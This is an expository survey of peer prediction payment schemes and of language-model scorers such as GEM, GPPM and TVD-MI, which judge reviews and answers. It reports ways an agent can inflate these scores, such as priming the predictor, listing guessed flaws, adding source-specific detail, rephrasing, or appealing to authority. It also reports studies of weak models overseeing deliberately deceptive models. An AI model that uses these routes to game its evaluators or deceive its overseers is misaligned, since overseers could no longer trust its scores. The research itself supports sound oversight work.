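Every reporting strategy is a way of altering the signal, so none can earn more than honesty. This holds even if the peer is dishonest, because y is whatever the peer submits. Honesty is therefore a dominant strategy, which it was not in Miller and colleagues' peer prediction. Under their payment, reviewers who all wrote "sound" without reading also earned more than honest ones, whereas here they earn the minimum.

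Dominance gives reviewers no reason to read if the peer's labels carry no information, since every strategy then earns zero. If the peer does read, Kong and Schoenebeck show that, for measures with a further convexity property, a reviewer who reads only a fraction of the proofs earns at most that fraction of the full reward. The best choice is then to read all of them or none. The inequality also covers only changes a reviewer makes to their own signal, so it doesn't rule out reviewers coordinating on something else they can both see.

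### Exact payments from a few proofs

To apply this principle, the payer needs the probabilities of the labels, but it sees only a list of labels. It could estimate the Shannon information from the observed frequencies, but on a short list this can score random labels higher than honest ones. With two proofs, the estimate is ln 2 = 0.69 if each reviewer used both labels, and zero otherwise. When paired with an honest peer, an honest reviewer would average 0.095 and a reviewer who flips a coin would average 0.111, because the coin produces both labels more often. Kong and Schoenebeck avoid this problem by assuming an unlimited supply of proofs.

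When the supply of proofs is limited, the payer needs a payment whose average exactly equals the measure. *Limits of Finite-Sample Dependence Measures under Data Processing Inequality* (Kong, 2026) sets out when such a payment exists. The probability of any sequence of reports on d proofs is a product of d joint probabilities, so the average of any payment based on those reports is a polynomial of degree at most d in the joint probabilities. Shannon's formula is not a polynomial because it contains a logarithm, so no fixed number of proofs is enough. Total variation is not a polynomial either, because it contains an absolute value, which Dasgupta and Ghosh could drop only because they assumed positive correlation.

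*Dominantly Truthful Multi-task Peer Prediction with a Constant Number of Tasks* (Kong, 2019) turns the square of the determinant, which is a polynomial, into a payment. The payer splits the proofs into two batches and makes a table for each, counting how often each pair of labels occurs. The payment is the product of the two tables' determinants. With two proofs in a batch, a table's determinant is 1 if the reviewers agree that one proof is "sound" and the other is "flaw". It is −1 if each reviewer uses both labels but they disagree on both proofs, and 0 otherwise. For honest reviewers, each table's determinant averages 0.08, twice the determinant of the joint probabilities. The batches are independent, so the payment averages 0.08² = 0.0064.

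Honest reporting is optimal because the determinant of a product of matrices is the product of their determinants. A reporting strategy multiplies the table of joint probabilities by a matrix T that lists how often each signal is reported as each label. The determinant of T lies between −1 and 1, and equals −1 or 1 only if T just renames the labels. For the reviewer who hides half of the flaws, the determinant of T is ½, so the table's determinant drops from 0.04 to 0.02 and the average payout falls to a quarter.

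Neither side needs to know a prior, and the reviewers can hold different ones. Each reviewer must treat all proofs the same way, which Kong considers reasonable if the proofs arrive in random order. Kong's 2026 paper cites a later result that relaxes this condition, showing that honesty is still a best response for a reviewer who chooses labels after looking at all the proofs together, as long as the other reviewers treat every proof the same way.

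The payment is exact on average but extremely noisy. If reading four proofs costs a reviewer $400, one point must be worth at least $62,500. An honest reviewer then receives nothing 98% of the time, receives $62,500 1.3% of the time, and owes $62,500 0.6% of the time. Using more proofs reduces the noise. In *Sample Complexity of Peer Prediction*, Aznag, Bowers and colleagues (2026) derive a version that ignores the order of the proofs and has the lowest variance of any exact determinant payment for a fixed number of proofs.

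They also prove that four proofs are the minimum when there are two labels. With three or fewer, the only exact payment that satisfies the data-processing inequality and pays nothing for independent reports is always zero on average. With four or five, the determinant payment is the only option, apart from rescaled versions of it. With six, other payments also work.

Two labels are independent exactly when the determinant is zero, so the determinant must be a factor of the polynomial. The average payout can't be negative, because a reviewer who ignores the signal gets zero and honesty must earn at least that. But the determinant changes sign when a reviewer swaps the labels, so it must appear as a factor twice. Each factor has degree two, so the minimum is four proofs.

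With n labels, the minimum number of tasks rises to 2n, as Kong proved in 2026, so five-star ratings need ten tasks. If one reviewer gives five-star ratings and the other only says yes or no, the five-star reviewer's average payout must be zero under any such rule. With three or more labels, the determinant can also be zero even when the reports are related, and honest work then earns nothing. Aznag and colleagues let the number of tasks vary at random and construct an exact payment for any number of labels that needs at most three tasks on average.

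### Why reviewers can still swap the labels

In the table above, a reviewer who swaps the two labels earns as much as an honest one. As with the Bayesian truth serum, a payer who doesn't know the prior can't pay reviewers more when everyone is honest than when everyone swaps the labels. Honest reports from a second population whose signals have the opposite names would look the same as swapped reports from the first, so the payer can't pay the two groups differently.

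Under the determinant payment, a reviewer who swaps the labels alone loses nothing. Under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule, a lone swapper loses 8 cents on average instead of gaining 8, but two reviewers who both swap earn the full amount. Swapping never earns extra, so reviewers have little reason to do it. A payer who knows one outside fact, such as that most proofs are sound, can usually tell which label means what.

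### Estimating the ratio for free text

Written reviews hardly ever repeat word for word, so the payer can't count how often each pair occurs. A language model has to estimate the relation instead. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Scoring Rules! Statistical and Strategic Alignment for Text Evaluation Metrics*, put the existing methods into one framework. All of them estimate something about the ratio r(x, y), which can also be written

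r(x, y) = p(y | x) / p(y),

or how much more likely the peer's review y becomes once the agent's review x is known. Some methods estimate the size of the ratio and others only whether it is above 1. They also differ in whether the model handles the text as tokens (the word fragments that language models process), as separate statements or as whole reports.

### Predicting the peer's review

Lu and colleagues' Generative Peer Prediction Mechanism (GPPM) replaces the known prior with a language model's forecast. A model first rewrites both reviews in a standard format, removing stylistic differences and summaries of the paper. The payer then gives the agent's review to a *predictor*, a language model used only for its probabilities, and prompts it for a second review of the same paper. The payer feeds in the peer's actual review as the response, token by token, and records the probability the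 predictor assigns to each token. The payout is the sum of the logarithms of these probabilities, log p(y | x), where x is the agent's review and y is the peer's. An agent who describes the gap in Lemma 3 makes the peer's sentence about Lemma 3 more predictable, and so earns more.

This is Miller and colleagues' payment applied to text. It works for a single proof because the predictor's training replaces the prior and the other proofs. The payer needs token probabilities, which some commercial services don't provide, so Lu and colleagues used the open model Llama 2.

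They also offer a version for models that return only text. It breaks the peer's review into separate judgments, asks a model to rate how strongly the agent's review supports or contradicts each one from −3 to 3, and adds up the ratings. They acknowledge that the total isn't an accurate probability estimate in general. The total also leaves out anything the agent wrote that the peer didn't mention, so an agent could list every plausible flaw to increase its chance of matching some that the peer raised.

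Xu, Schoenebeck and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking LLMs' Judgments with No Gold Standard*, adapted the method for ranking language models as reviewers. Their Generative Estimator for Mutual Information, GEM, runs the predictor twice, with and without the agent's review in the prompt, and pays the difference:

log p(y | x) − log p(y).

If the peer's review has a log probability of −300 by itself and −288 after the agent's review, the GPPM score is −288. GEM subtracts the −300, which gives a score of 12. The subtracted term doesn't depend on the agent, so the incentives are the same. But GPPM scores vary with the length and predictability of the peer's review, while GEM measures what the agent added, so its scores are comparable across papers. With the labels of the running example, the honest GPPM score averages −0.4728 and the prior forecast of 80% "sound" averages −0.5004. The difference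 of 0.028 is the Shannon information. Like GPPM, GEM needs token probabilities and uses the same rewriting step.

A model that predicts peer reviews is harder to manipulate than one that judges quality, because its probabilities must add up to 1. An agent can't make every possible review more likely at once, so it gains only if its text shifts probability towards the reviews that peers actually write. With a perfect predictor, only information about the paper could do this. But a real predictor may start with inaccurate probabilities, which an agent can correct without reading the paper.

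Suppose the predictor starts at 50% "sound", although peers report "sound" 80% of the time. An agent who writes "nearly all proofs in this batch are sound" might move the predictor to 80%. GEM would then pay

0.8 · ln(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 · ln(0.2/0.5) = 0.19

on average, about seven times the information in an honest label. Written reviews offer many similar openings, such as typical vocabulary, tone and layout, and the rewriting step can close only some of them.

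Repeating the paper's abstract can also raise the score, because it helps predict the topics of the peer's review. Both methods have a variant that adds the abstract to every prompt, so the predictor already has it and the agent is rewarded only for information beyond it. Lu and colleagues show that, under their assumptions, this narrows the guaranteed gap between skimming and doing nothing but preserves the one between skimming and careful reading.

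### Asking whether two reports match

Robertson and Koyejo (2025), in *Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step*, replace the probabilities with a yes-or-no question. Their method, TVD-MI, estimates total variation. The payer forms real pairs of reports about the same source and shuffled pairs about different sources, and asks a model whether the two reports in each pair describe the same source. The score is

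true-positive rate + true-negative rate − 1,

where the true-positive rate is the share of real pairs that the model calls real, and the true-negative rate is the share of shuffled pairs that it calls shuffled. If the model recognises 90% of the real pairs and 85% of the shuffled ones, the score is 0.75. A model that always answers yes gives 1 + 0 − 1 = 0.

Total variation is the largest possible gap between how often a yes-or-no test answers yes on real pairs and how often it does on shuffled pairs. The best test answers yes whenever r(x, y) is above 1, so the model never needs to estimate the ratio's size. In the running example, the best test answers yes whenever the labels match. This happens for 76% of real pairs and 68% of shuffled ones, so the gap is again 0.08. TVD-MI is in effect Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule with a language model deciding what counts as a match. A worse test gives a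 lower score, so on average TVD-MI can understate the shared information but never overstate it.

This method needs no token probabilities and works with any model that answers questions, but it needs reports on other sources for the shuffled pairs. Robertson and Koyejo also have a statistical reason to prefer total variation. Shannon information has no upper limit, and we can't reliably certify large amounts of it from a small sample without assumptions about how the reports are distributed. By their bound, with 100 pairs we can certify at most about 13 nats (units based on natural logarithms) at 95% confidence, however much information the reports share. Total variation never exceeds 1, and with the same sample we can certify values up to almost 1.

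The agent's text still goes straight into the model's prompt. An instruction such as "always answer yes" gains the agent nothing, because it raises the "yes" rate on shuffled pairs as well. But any detail that identifies the source raises the score. A review that names the theorem and restates its lemmas is easy to match with another review of the same proof, even if it never says whether the proof is sound. Once a pair is recognisable, finding the gap in the proof adds almost nothing to the score. Robertson and Koyejo acknowledge that their guarantee doesn't cover an agent who adds source-specific detail to increase the overlap, whether or not the detail is useful.

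### Matching one statement at a time

Xu, Lu and colleagues' 2026 framework includes combinations of choices that nobody had tried, and one of them led to a finer version of TVD-MI. In this version, a model splits the peer's review into separate statements, such as "the induction step fails for odd n", and judges whether the agent's review supports each one. A statement counts as ½ if it is supported and −½ if it isn't. The payer averages these values, repeats the process with reviews of other papers, and subtracts the second average from the first.

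The halves cancel, so the score is the share of the peer's statements that the agent's review supports, minus the share of statements in unrelated reviews that it supports. If the agent's review supports three of the peer's five statements and 10% of the statements in unrelated reviews, the score is 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5. A remark like "the writing could be clearer" tends to support statements in both sets, so it adds little to the score. Naming the theorem is no longer enough, because the agent's review has to support what the peer said about it. Splitting a review into statements can lose information, but Xu and colleagues argue that models judge single claims more reliably than long passages. On average, the score still can't exceed the true total variation between the two reviews.

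A payer can run this version with any text-only model, but the model has to split the peer's review correctly as well as judge each statement. The prompt for each statement includes the agent's whole review. A statement scores −½ whether the agent's review contradicts it or doesn't mention it, so an invented flaw lowers the agent's score only if it stops the review from supporting something the peer wrote. An agent can therefore list many possible flaws specific to the proof. Some may match the peer's statements, and few will match reviews of other papers. An ideal model would treat such a list as weak evidence about any one flaw, but a model that checks only whether the review supports a statement may give the agent full credit.

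## Do shared-information scores resist manipulation better than quality judges?

Rewriting a report without new information can't raise its true mutual information with a peer's report. But the agent is paid according to a language model's estimate, which can rise even when the true value doesn't. Xu and colleagues (2026) bound how much an agent can gain this way. Suppose the average score is within ε of the true mutual information for every version of a report the agent might submit. A manipulated report then scores at most ε above its true information, which is no greater than the honest report's, and the honest report scores at most ε below its own. So manipulation gains at most 2ε on average. Nobody knows ε for text written to mislead the model, which may be unlike anything the model has handled before, so only experiments can show how well these scores resist manipulation.

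Xu and colleagues distinguish two properties a payer might want in a score. A score is *statistically aligned* if it correlates with human ratings of ordinary texts. It is *strategically aligned* if it resists manipulation and falls when a text loses relevant information. Developers usually test only for statistical alignment.

### Agreement with people and resistance to rewriting

In the 2024 paper that introduced GEM, Xu and colleagues compared it with a GPT-4o judge on about 180 student reviews of class projects. The judge's scores had a rank correlation of 0.54 with the instructor's grades, against 0.43 for GEM. (A rank correlation is 1 when two orderings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated.) They then altered reviews of 300 conference papers. Rephrasing the reviews or adding empty sentences raised the judge's average score by 0.10 to 0.19 standard deviations, but did not significantly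 raise GEM's.

The 2026 study is much larger, covering seven datasets: three of peer reviews, two of summaries and two of answers to questions. All the scorers, including the judges, compared each text with a reference, such as another review of the same paper or an expert's answer. Xu and colleagues measured how well the scores correlated with human ratings on the four datasets that include a numerical rating for each text. For the degradation tests, they removed or corrupted content and counted a failure if the average score did not fall significantly. For the manipulation tests, they changed wording or tone, or added filler, and counted a failure if the average score rose significantly.

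| scorer | correlation with human ratings (lowest and highest of four datasets) | failures in 37 degradation tests | failures in 30 manipulation tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 as judge | 0.30 to 0.62 | 4 | 18 |
| GPT-5-mini as judge | 0.26 to 0.63 | 5 | 19 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 as judge | 0.32 to 0.57 | 5 | 20 |
| GPT-4o-mini as judge | 0.21 to 0.53 | 10 | 26 |
| GEM | 0.11 to 0.48 | 5 | 7 |
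| TVD-MI, whole reports | 0.04 to 0.29 | 15 | 0 |
| TVD-MI, statement by statement | 0.20 to 0.47 | 3 | 0 |

On three of the four datasets, every judge agreed with people better than every information score did, so a payer who looked only at correlation would choose a judge. The gap was small for student reviews, where GEM reached 0.460 and Haiku 4.5 reached 0.462 on one dataset. It was large for news summaries, where the judges scored between 0.40 and 0.48 and no information score exceeded 0.21.

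The manipulation results suggest the opposite. Rephrasing alone fooled the judges in 22 of 28 tests, while filler sentences worked in only 7 of 28. Hedging every claim and exaggerating every claim both raised scores. On one set of answers, hedging raised Haiku 4.5's scores by 0.48 standard deviations and exaggeration by 0.40. Since these opposite changes of tone had similar effects, the judge was probably responding to the polish of a machine rewrite rather than to the tone.

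A reviewer deserves part of the gain from rephrasing a review if the payer values clear writing. But a payer who wants to know whether a proof has a gap learns nothing from a rewrite that any reviewer could get from a language model without opening the file.

Haiku 4.5 failed 20 of the 30 manipulation tests as a judge, but none when it answered the matching questions inside either version of TVD-MI. Because the model was the same, the difference comes from what the payer asks it and how the payer combines the answers. Polish that makes a review seem to match its peer's review should also make it seem to match reviews of other papers, so subtracting the matches with other papers' reviews cancels the effect.

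Scores based on information measures can still be poor. Xu and colleagues tried twelve ways of estimating mutual information, and several ranked texts in roughly the opposite order to people. One of them aimed to estimate total variation, as TVD-MI does, but asked the model for the ratio of actual to independent frequency instead of whether a statement had support. Its correlation with the grades on one set of student reviews was −0.40. They tested only the three most promising methods for manipulation, so the low failure counts don't cover the other nine.

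### Scores that miss lost content

A score that never changes would pass all 30 manipulation tests, so the degradation tests are essential. Whole-report TVD-MI fails 15 of the 37 degradation tests.

In this version of TVD-MI, the model judges whether two reports describe the same source, and the failures fit that question. When Xu and colleagues replaced a conference review with a review of a different paper, the average score fell by 9 standard deviations. Reversing a review's verdict changed the score by only −0.05, well within the margin of error. On two datasets, TVD-MI scores even rose after a model had compressed the texts to a small fraction of their length.

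Scoring statement by statement fixes most of this. The statement-level scorer failed 3 of the 37 tests, the fewest of any scorer, and it gave lower scores to reviews with a reversed verdict on all three peer-review datasets.

All three of its failures involved *surface reports*, fluent texts that Haiku 4.5 wrote from only a paper's abstract, the opening of a news story, or the question itself. A payer faces the same problem when a reviewer reads only the first page and writes a confident review. On the two question-answering datasets, no scorer marked these texts down. The information scores barely changed, and the judges scored the surface reports higher than the original answers. On medical questions, the difference was 1.01 standard deviations for GPT-5-mini, 1.18 for Sonnet 4.5, and 1.21 for Haiku 4.5. Haiku may have given its own writing higher scores, but that wouldn't explain the similar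 result from GPT-5-mini, which comes from another company.

It is less clear that the judges were wrong. A model that answers a medical question from memory may give a better answer than the dataset's, which was also machine-generated. The peer-review results are easier to interpret, because nobody can assess a paper's experiments from its abstract. On conference reviews, Sonnet 4.5 (+0.05) and GPT-5-mini (+0.03) scored the surface reports about the same as the reviewers' own reports, while statement-level TVD-MI scores were significantly lower for the surface reports. But on student project reviews, the judges also scored the surface reports lower, by at least 1.5 standard deviations.

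### Telling honest agents from dishonest ones

Robertson and Koyejo tested which scorers could tell differently instructed agents apart, rather than altering finished texts. They created the agents by giving GPT-4o-mini about 30 sets of instructions in each of ten domains. Two domains were translation, seven were summarisation and one was peer review of machine-learning papers. *Good-faith* agents did the task accurately, sometimes in an odd style. *Problematic* agents distorted the content or made little effort. For example, one summariser changed facts, and another hinted at conspiracies that weren't in the article.

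They measured the gap between the two groups' average scores in standard deviations. Averaging their results over the ten domains gives 5.3 for TVD-MI, 2.4 for GPPM and 2.0 for a score built like GEM. The quality judge used the same GPT-4o-mini as TVD-MI, but its gap was only 0.3 when it was given the competing texts without their source. In three domains its gap was significantly negative, meaning that it gave the problematic agents higher scores on average. The largest negative gap was −1.69, in peer review.

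When the judge is given the source text, its average gap rises to 3.5, higher than for GPPM or the GEM-like score. It also beat TVD-MI on medical summaries, by 8.1 to 6.5, and on literary translation, by 3.5 to 3.1. When Robertson and Koyejo repeated those two domains with the larger model Llama 3.3 70B, the judge's lead grew to 9.7 against 6.7 for the summaries and 4.7 against 1.9 for the translations, though the translation figures rest on 30 texts and have wide margins of error. In these two domains, a judge can check claims against the source, so it can supply the outside evidence that an honest payout needs.

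The gaps of five or six standard deviations are between the averages of whole groups of agents, so they don't show how often an individual comparison is right. To measure that, Robertson and Koyejo used the *area under the curve*, or AUC, which here is the probability that a pair of faithful agents outscores a pair with one faithful and one problematic agent. Guessing would give 0.5. TVD-MI scored between 0.70 and 0.77 on translation and summarisation, and the judge with the source scored between 0.65 and 0.74. A payer relying on single TVD-MI comparisons would therefore get about a quarter of them wrong.

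This test suits TVD-MI better than it suits the judge. It checks whether pairs of similar agents score higher than mixed pairs, which is close to what TVD-MI measures directly, while the judge's preferences had to be averaged over many opponents before they could be used. The experimenters also assigned the labels themselves. For example, they counted a translation in words a child could understand as low effort, but a judge that preferred it wasn't necessarily wrong.

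No method did much better than chance on peer review. The AUC was 0.54 for TVD-MI, 0.48 for both the judge with the source and the GEM-like score, and 0.42 for GPPM. More data doesn't solve the problem. In *Identity-Link IRT for Label-Free LLM Evaluation*, Robertson (2025) averaged each agent's TVD-MI scores over all the texts in a domain before ranking the agents. The AUC was 0.97 for medical summaries and 0.94 for literary translation, but only 0.65 for peer review.

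The scores for particular agents suggest why.

| type of review | TVD-MI | judge with the source |
|---|---|---|
| faithful agent | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| low-effort agent | 0.89 | 0.54 |
| agent that altered the paper's results | 0.89 | 0.57 |
| agent that misdescribed the paper's method | 0.76 | 0.62 |
| human reviewer | 0.82 | 0.44 |

TVD-MI detected reviews that misdescribed the method, which look as if they belong to another paper. It barely distinguished careful reviews from lazy ones or from those with altered results, because all three are easy to match to the paper. The judge separated these better but ranked the human reviewers last.

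News summaries show a similar problem. TVD-MI barely separated human summaries (0.64) from the conspiracy-minded agent's (0.62). The judge that saw the source did worse, giving the human summaries 0.23 and the conspiracy-minded agent's 0.70. The human summaries averaged 43 words, compared with 106 for the faithful agent's, so both methods had less text to assess. The other agents were all the same model under different instructions, so a human summary had fewer close matches among them.

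Robertson and Koyejo then tested resistance to manipulation on one dataset, summaries of Reddit posts. They applied four fixed transformations that changed the surface of the text but not its meaning. The table gives the AUC before and after each transformation.

| scorer | before | letter case | formatting | padding | inserted pattern | average after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TVD-MI | 0.77 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
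| judge with the source | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.61 |
| GEM-like score | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.59 |
| GPPM | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.59 |

TVD-MI was the best scorer both before the transformations and after each one. It lost 0.04 on average, as did the judge with the source, so on this evidence TVD-MI is more accurate than the judge but about equally fragile. Robertson and Koyejo instead take its lead after the transformations as evidence that it is more robust. The GEM-like score lost more than twice as much, which is consistent with their argument that bounded measures such as total variation are safer than Shannon information.

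TVD-MI scores also rose under all four transformations, by 0.03 to 0.11, and three of the four rises were statistically significant. By the criterion of Xu and colleagues, those would count as failures, although TVD-MI failed none of their 30 tests. Changing the case of letters adds no information, so the rise under that transformation must come from error in the model's matching. TVD-MI is guaranteed never to overstate the shared information on average, but if the estimate starts too low, a manipulation can still push it up towards the true value and increase the agent's reward.

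### Verdicts that change after a challenge

Some payers let agents dispute a verdict, which gives agents a way to influence the judge beyond the submitted text. Dutta and Moharir (2026), in *Stability vs. Manipulability*, asked GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to choose the better answer in 100 pairs, then continued the conversation. When they repeated the original question, 2 of 200 verdicts changed. When they neutrally asked the judges to reconsider, none changed. But when they argued for the rejected answer, the judges reversed 49% of their verdicts. Appeals to authority were the most effective challenge, with 74% reversed.

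Where there was a human preference to compare against, 64% of these reversals moved the verdict away from it, mostly because the original verdicts were usually right. The judges gave up 54% of their wrong verdicts and 45% of their right ones, so the challenges were of some use for finding errors.

In a second experiment, Dutta and Moharir chose which answer to argue for without regard to the original verdict. The judges then reversed 19% of their verdicts, and the challenges did not move them towards the favoured answer on balance. The reported figures imply that the judges reversed about a fifth of their verdicts even when the challenger agreed with them. Being challenged seems to make these judges reverse verdicts whichever answer the challenger supports. This is still a problem for the payer, because only agents who lost will appeal, and any reversal helps them. Between a fifth and a half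 of the appeals would succeed, depending on which experiment is the better guide.

A payer can avoid this by refusing appeals, or by sending them to a fresh judge that sees neither the first verdict nor the argument about it. Developers often check a judge's reliability by repeating the question, but that wouldn't have revealed this weakness. The experiment covered only two related models, both older than most of the judges in the comparison by Xu and colleagues. It also didn't test whether the model inside an information score would be swayed as easily.

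### How much the passed tests prove

In the manipulation tests, a pass means only that the average score didn't rise significantly. A noisy score passes more easily, because noise hides small rises. On the conference reviews, hedging raised GEM's score by 0.13 standard deviations, which counted as a failure. Whole-report TVD-MI passed with an estimated change of −0.05, but the margin of error was 0.16, so a true rise of up to 0.11 would fit the data. The evidence for the statement-level version is stronger. Its score fell by 0.19, with a margin of error of 0.08, so it penalised hedging.

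GEM's seven failures were mostly small. The same hedging raised GEM scores by 0.13 and the scores Haiku 4.5 gave as a judge by 0.59. Rephrasing raised GEM scores by 0.07, compared with 0.25 for Sonnet 4.5 and 0.17 for GPT-5-mini.

That result for rephrasing also shows how much a pass depends on which manipulation was tried. GEM passed the rephrasing test in 2024 but failed it in 2026 on conference reviews. Five of its seven failures came from that dataset. Xu and colleagues think the result probably changed because the newer instructions let the rewriting model reorganise a review, whereas the old ones mainly asked for better language. A modest change to the instructions may therefore have turned a pass into a failure, and both TVD-MI scores have been tested only with the 2026 instructions.

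In both studies, the experimenters chose the manipulations in advance and applied them to every text. No agent saw its score, tried again and kept what worked, as agents do in training. Xu and colleagues leave such tests to future work. An average over all texts can also hide manipulations that raise scores only for certain reports, which an agent could learn to recognise. Newer models might also have resisted manipulation better as judges. GPT-4o-mini, the oldest of the four, failed most often, though the other three each failed at least 18 tests.

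Robertson and Koyejo also did not test the agent that their guarantee leaves out, which adds details of the source only to increase its overlap with a peer's report. The closest evidence comes from the 2024 paper on GEM, in which Xu and colleagues had language models review conference papers and scored those reviews against human ones. Several large models outscored the average human reviewer. The researchers suspected that the models were repeating strengths and weaknesses that the papers' authors had already stated, which human reviewers tend to leave out. When they gave the predictor a summary of those statements in advance, repeating them no longer raised a review's score, and the human reviewers scored highest.

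That remedy works when the payer can identify in advance which information is easy to copy. For a proof, the payer could give the predictor the theorem, the definitions and the statements of the lemmas, but it could not list every flaw an agent might guess at.

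## Can a weak model oversee stronger ones with peer prediction?

A payer may have to score agents that are more capable than any model it trusts. If the payer's model can't follow a review of a difficult proof, it can only judge the review's quality by how convincing it sounds. A predictor only has to forecast one agent's answer from another's, without deciding who is right. In *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026) tested whether a weak model can do this for much stronger ones, using predictors with 135 million to 7 billion parameters (adjustable numbers whose count roughly measures a model's size). They report an *inverse scaling* effect, in which deception is easier to detect from the scores when the predictor is smaller relative to the agents.

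### Source, target and predictor

Qiu and colleagues put the same question to several models, which they call participants, and then go through the participants in pairs. In each pair, one participant is the *source*, whose answer earns the score, and the other is the *target*. A predictor (Qiu and colleagues call it an "expert") gives the probability of the target's answer with and without the source's answer in the prompt. The source earns

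log Pr(target | source) − log Pr(target).

This is the GEM formula with another model's answer in place of a human review. In one example, the predictor assigns the target's answer a log probability of −309.0 by itself and −325.4 after the source's answer. The source scores −16.4 because its answer made the predictor worse at predicting the target's answer. A participant's total is the sum of its scores as a source over all targets and predictors. Participants get no score as targets, but they have no information about which role an answer will play.

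The prompt describes the source and target as two students, Alice and Bob, who answer independently. It shows three earlier questions with both students' answers, then the new question with Alice's answer. The score uses the probability the predictor assigns to Bob's actual answer, both with this prompt and with a comparison prompt that leaves Alice out. Only the predictor's token probabilities are needed, so a small open model can score participants that are available only through a commercial service.

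The published pseudocode also pairs each participant with itself, although the proofs exclude those pairs. Including those pairs would reward long and unusual answers, because such answers become much easier to predict once they appear in the prompt.

### When honesty is an equilibrium

Qiu and colleagues prove that if all participants and predictors share a prior, honesty is an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium gives any agent a higher expected payoff. Whoever assigns the rewards doesn't need to know the prior. Honesty is an equilibrium for the same reason as in Miller and colleagues' scheme.

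That scheme has no such guarantee about other equilibria. Here, in any equilibrium, the predictor accounts for how participants distort their answers. The average score is then the mutual information between the distorted answers. This can't exceed the average score for honest answers, by the data-processing inequality. If everyone always writes "sound", the predictor already predicts that answer, so they all earn zero.

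This depends on the predictor adapting. Suppose all the reviewers in the running example write "sound", but the predictor still predicts as if labels were honest. It gives the peer's "sound" label a probability of 0.80 before seeing the reviewer's label and 0.85 after. Each reviewer then earns ln(0.85/0.80) = 0.061 per proof, more than twice the 0.028 that honest work averages. A reviewer who switched to "flaw" would score ln(0.60/0.80) = −0.29, so nobody gains by switching. Qiu and colleagues did not train their predictors, though the three earlier questions in the prompt give a predictor some chance to detect such a pattern.

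*Mutual Evaluation and Supervision without Peers* (Robertson, 2026) compares fixed scoring rules with rules that the payer re-optimises for the reports it receives. Its results imply that a fixed rule never rewards any combination of strategies more than honesty if it is the best rule for honest reports and its score can never exceed the information the reports share, as with total variation. The log ratio has no such limit when the predictor's forecasts are out of date, so it can reward information the reports don't share.

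Real models don't share a prior, so Qiu and colleagues also prove a weaker result for agents whose priors are independent draws from one population. It uses a slightly different score, which averages the predictors' probabilities before taking logarithms. With probability 1 − δ, nobody can gain more than ε per pairing by lying, provided that the number of participants and the number of predictors are both at least

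(16(I₀ + L₀)/ε) · ln((I₀ + L₀)/ε + |A|/δ).

Here I₀ limits how much one answer can change the log probability of another, L₀ limits how far two agents' log probabilities for the same answer can differ, and |A| is the number of possible answers. A large pool helps because a lie that suits one agent's beliefs won't suit every agent's.

The theorem's guarantee requires a very large pool. With I₀ + L₀ = 2, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the formula requires 320 × ln 100, or about 1,470, participants and as many predictors for a question with four possible answers. For free text of up to about 1,000 characters, it requires about 1.6 million of each. A tolerance of 0.1 is also more than three times the reward for an honest label in the running example. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so smaller pools may work just as well. However, the theorem doesn't cover the handful of models in the experiments.

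A diverse set of models is also hard to obtain. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models tend to make the same errors, especially accurate models and those from the same developer. Adding more models may therefore increase diversity less than expected.

A more basic problem for oversight is knowledge that only one agent has. If the strongest reviewer finds a gap that no peer could detect, reporting it doesn't help predict the peers' reviews, so the reviewer gets no reward for it. In slides for a talk on the work, Qiu and colleagues suggest making the group large and diverse, so that no agent can be sure it is the only one who knows something, though they describe this as more of a heuristic than a robust solution. It is least likely to help with the most capable model in the pool, which is the one that most needs oversight.

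### Scoring honest and deceptive models

Qiu and colleagues collected 37,079 questions in 85 domains, including mathematics, medicine, law and general knowledge. They turned multiple-choice questions into open ones and used the known answers only to check results. They used a 7-billion-parameter (7B) predictor to score the 8B, 70B and 405B versions of Llama 3.1, and larger versions generally scored higher.

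To test resistance to deception, researchers ran copies of one model under different instructions. Honest copies were told to give detailed, informative answers, and deceptive copies were told to give false but extremely convincing ones. They removed any admission that an answer was false, then measured how well a higher score predicted honesty. They repeated this for three participant models, with 2, 8 and 27 billion parameters, and six predictors. For comparison, the same small models also served as quality judges, grading answers from 1 to 10.

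The judges did worse than chance against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size, while peer prediction still worked when the size gap exceeded 100 times. However, only one of the 18 pairings, the 27B model with the 135M predictor (200 to 1), has a gap that large. Every judge at least five times smaller than the deceptive models had 3 billion parameters or fewer. Models that small are poor graders of almost anything, so the result doesn't show that a much larger judge would also fail against a model 20 times its size.

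The theorems don't explain why honest participants should outscore deceptive ones. They compare what one participant would earn by being honest with what it would earn by lying, whereas a ranking compares different participants. With a perfect predictor, the score is the logarithm of the ratio r(x, y), which is the same whichever answer comes from the source. If one reviewer in the running example reports "flaw" and the other reports "sound", both score ln 0.75 = −0.29, whoever is right. A perfect predictor therefore can't rank two participants, and any difference between their scores must come from a real predictor's imperfections.

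With real predictors, honest and deceptive copies of a model do score differently. The next table shows how often the honest copy scored higher when the two were the only participants.

| predictor | Mistral 7B participants | Qwen2.5 7B participants | Qwen2.5 3B participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 74% | 80% | 76% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 79% | 77% | 75% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 70% | 44% | 54% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 77% | 74% | 75% |
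| Mistral 7B | 53% | 67% | 65% |

The two smallest predictors are reliably better than chance, though they get between a fifth and a quarter of the comparisons wrong. But accuracy doesn't rise steadily as the predictor shrinks. The 3B Qwen predictor does worse than both the smaller and larger Qwen predictors. The two 7B predictors also differ by 24 points on the same participants, so model family seems to matter as much as size.

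With more than two participants, an answer might score highly only because it resembles the majority's. To check for this, Qiu and colleagues mixed models from three developers, with equal numbers of honest and deceptive ones, and saw the same general trend. In another experiment with a 7B predictor, though, the scores favoured deceptive participants once they made up at least half of the group.

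### Why a wider gap might help

Qiu and colleagues explain inverse scaling by comparing the predictor to a juror who has to guess what a defendant will say after hearing from an informant. A capable juror can work out the answer alone, so the informant's testimony changes little. A juror far weaker than the defendant has to rely on the informant. Honest testimony then improves the guess a great deal, and false testimony harms it more than it would harm a capable juror's, so the gap between the scores for honest and false testimony grows.

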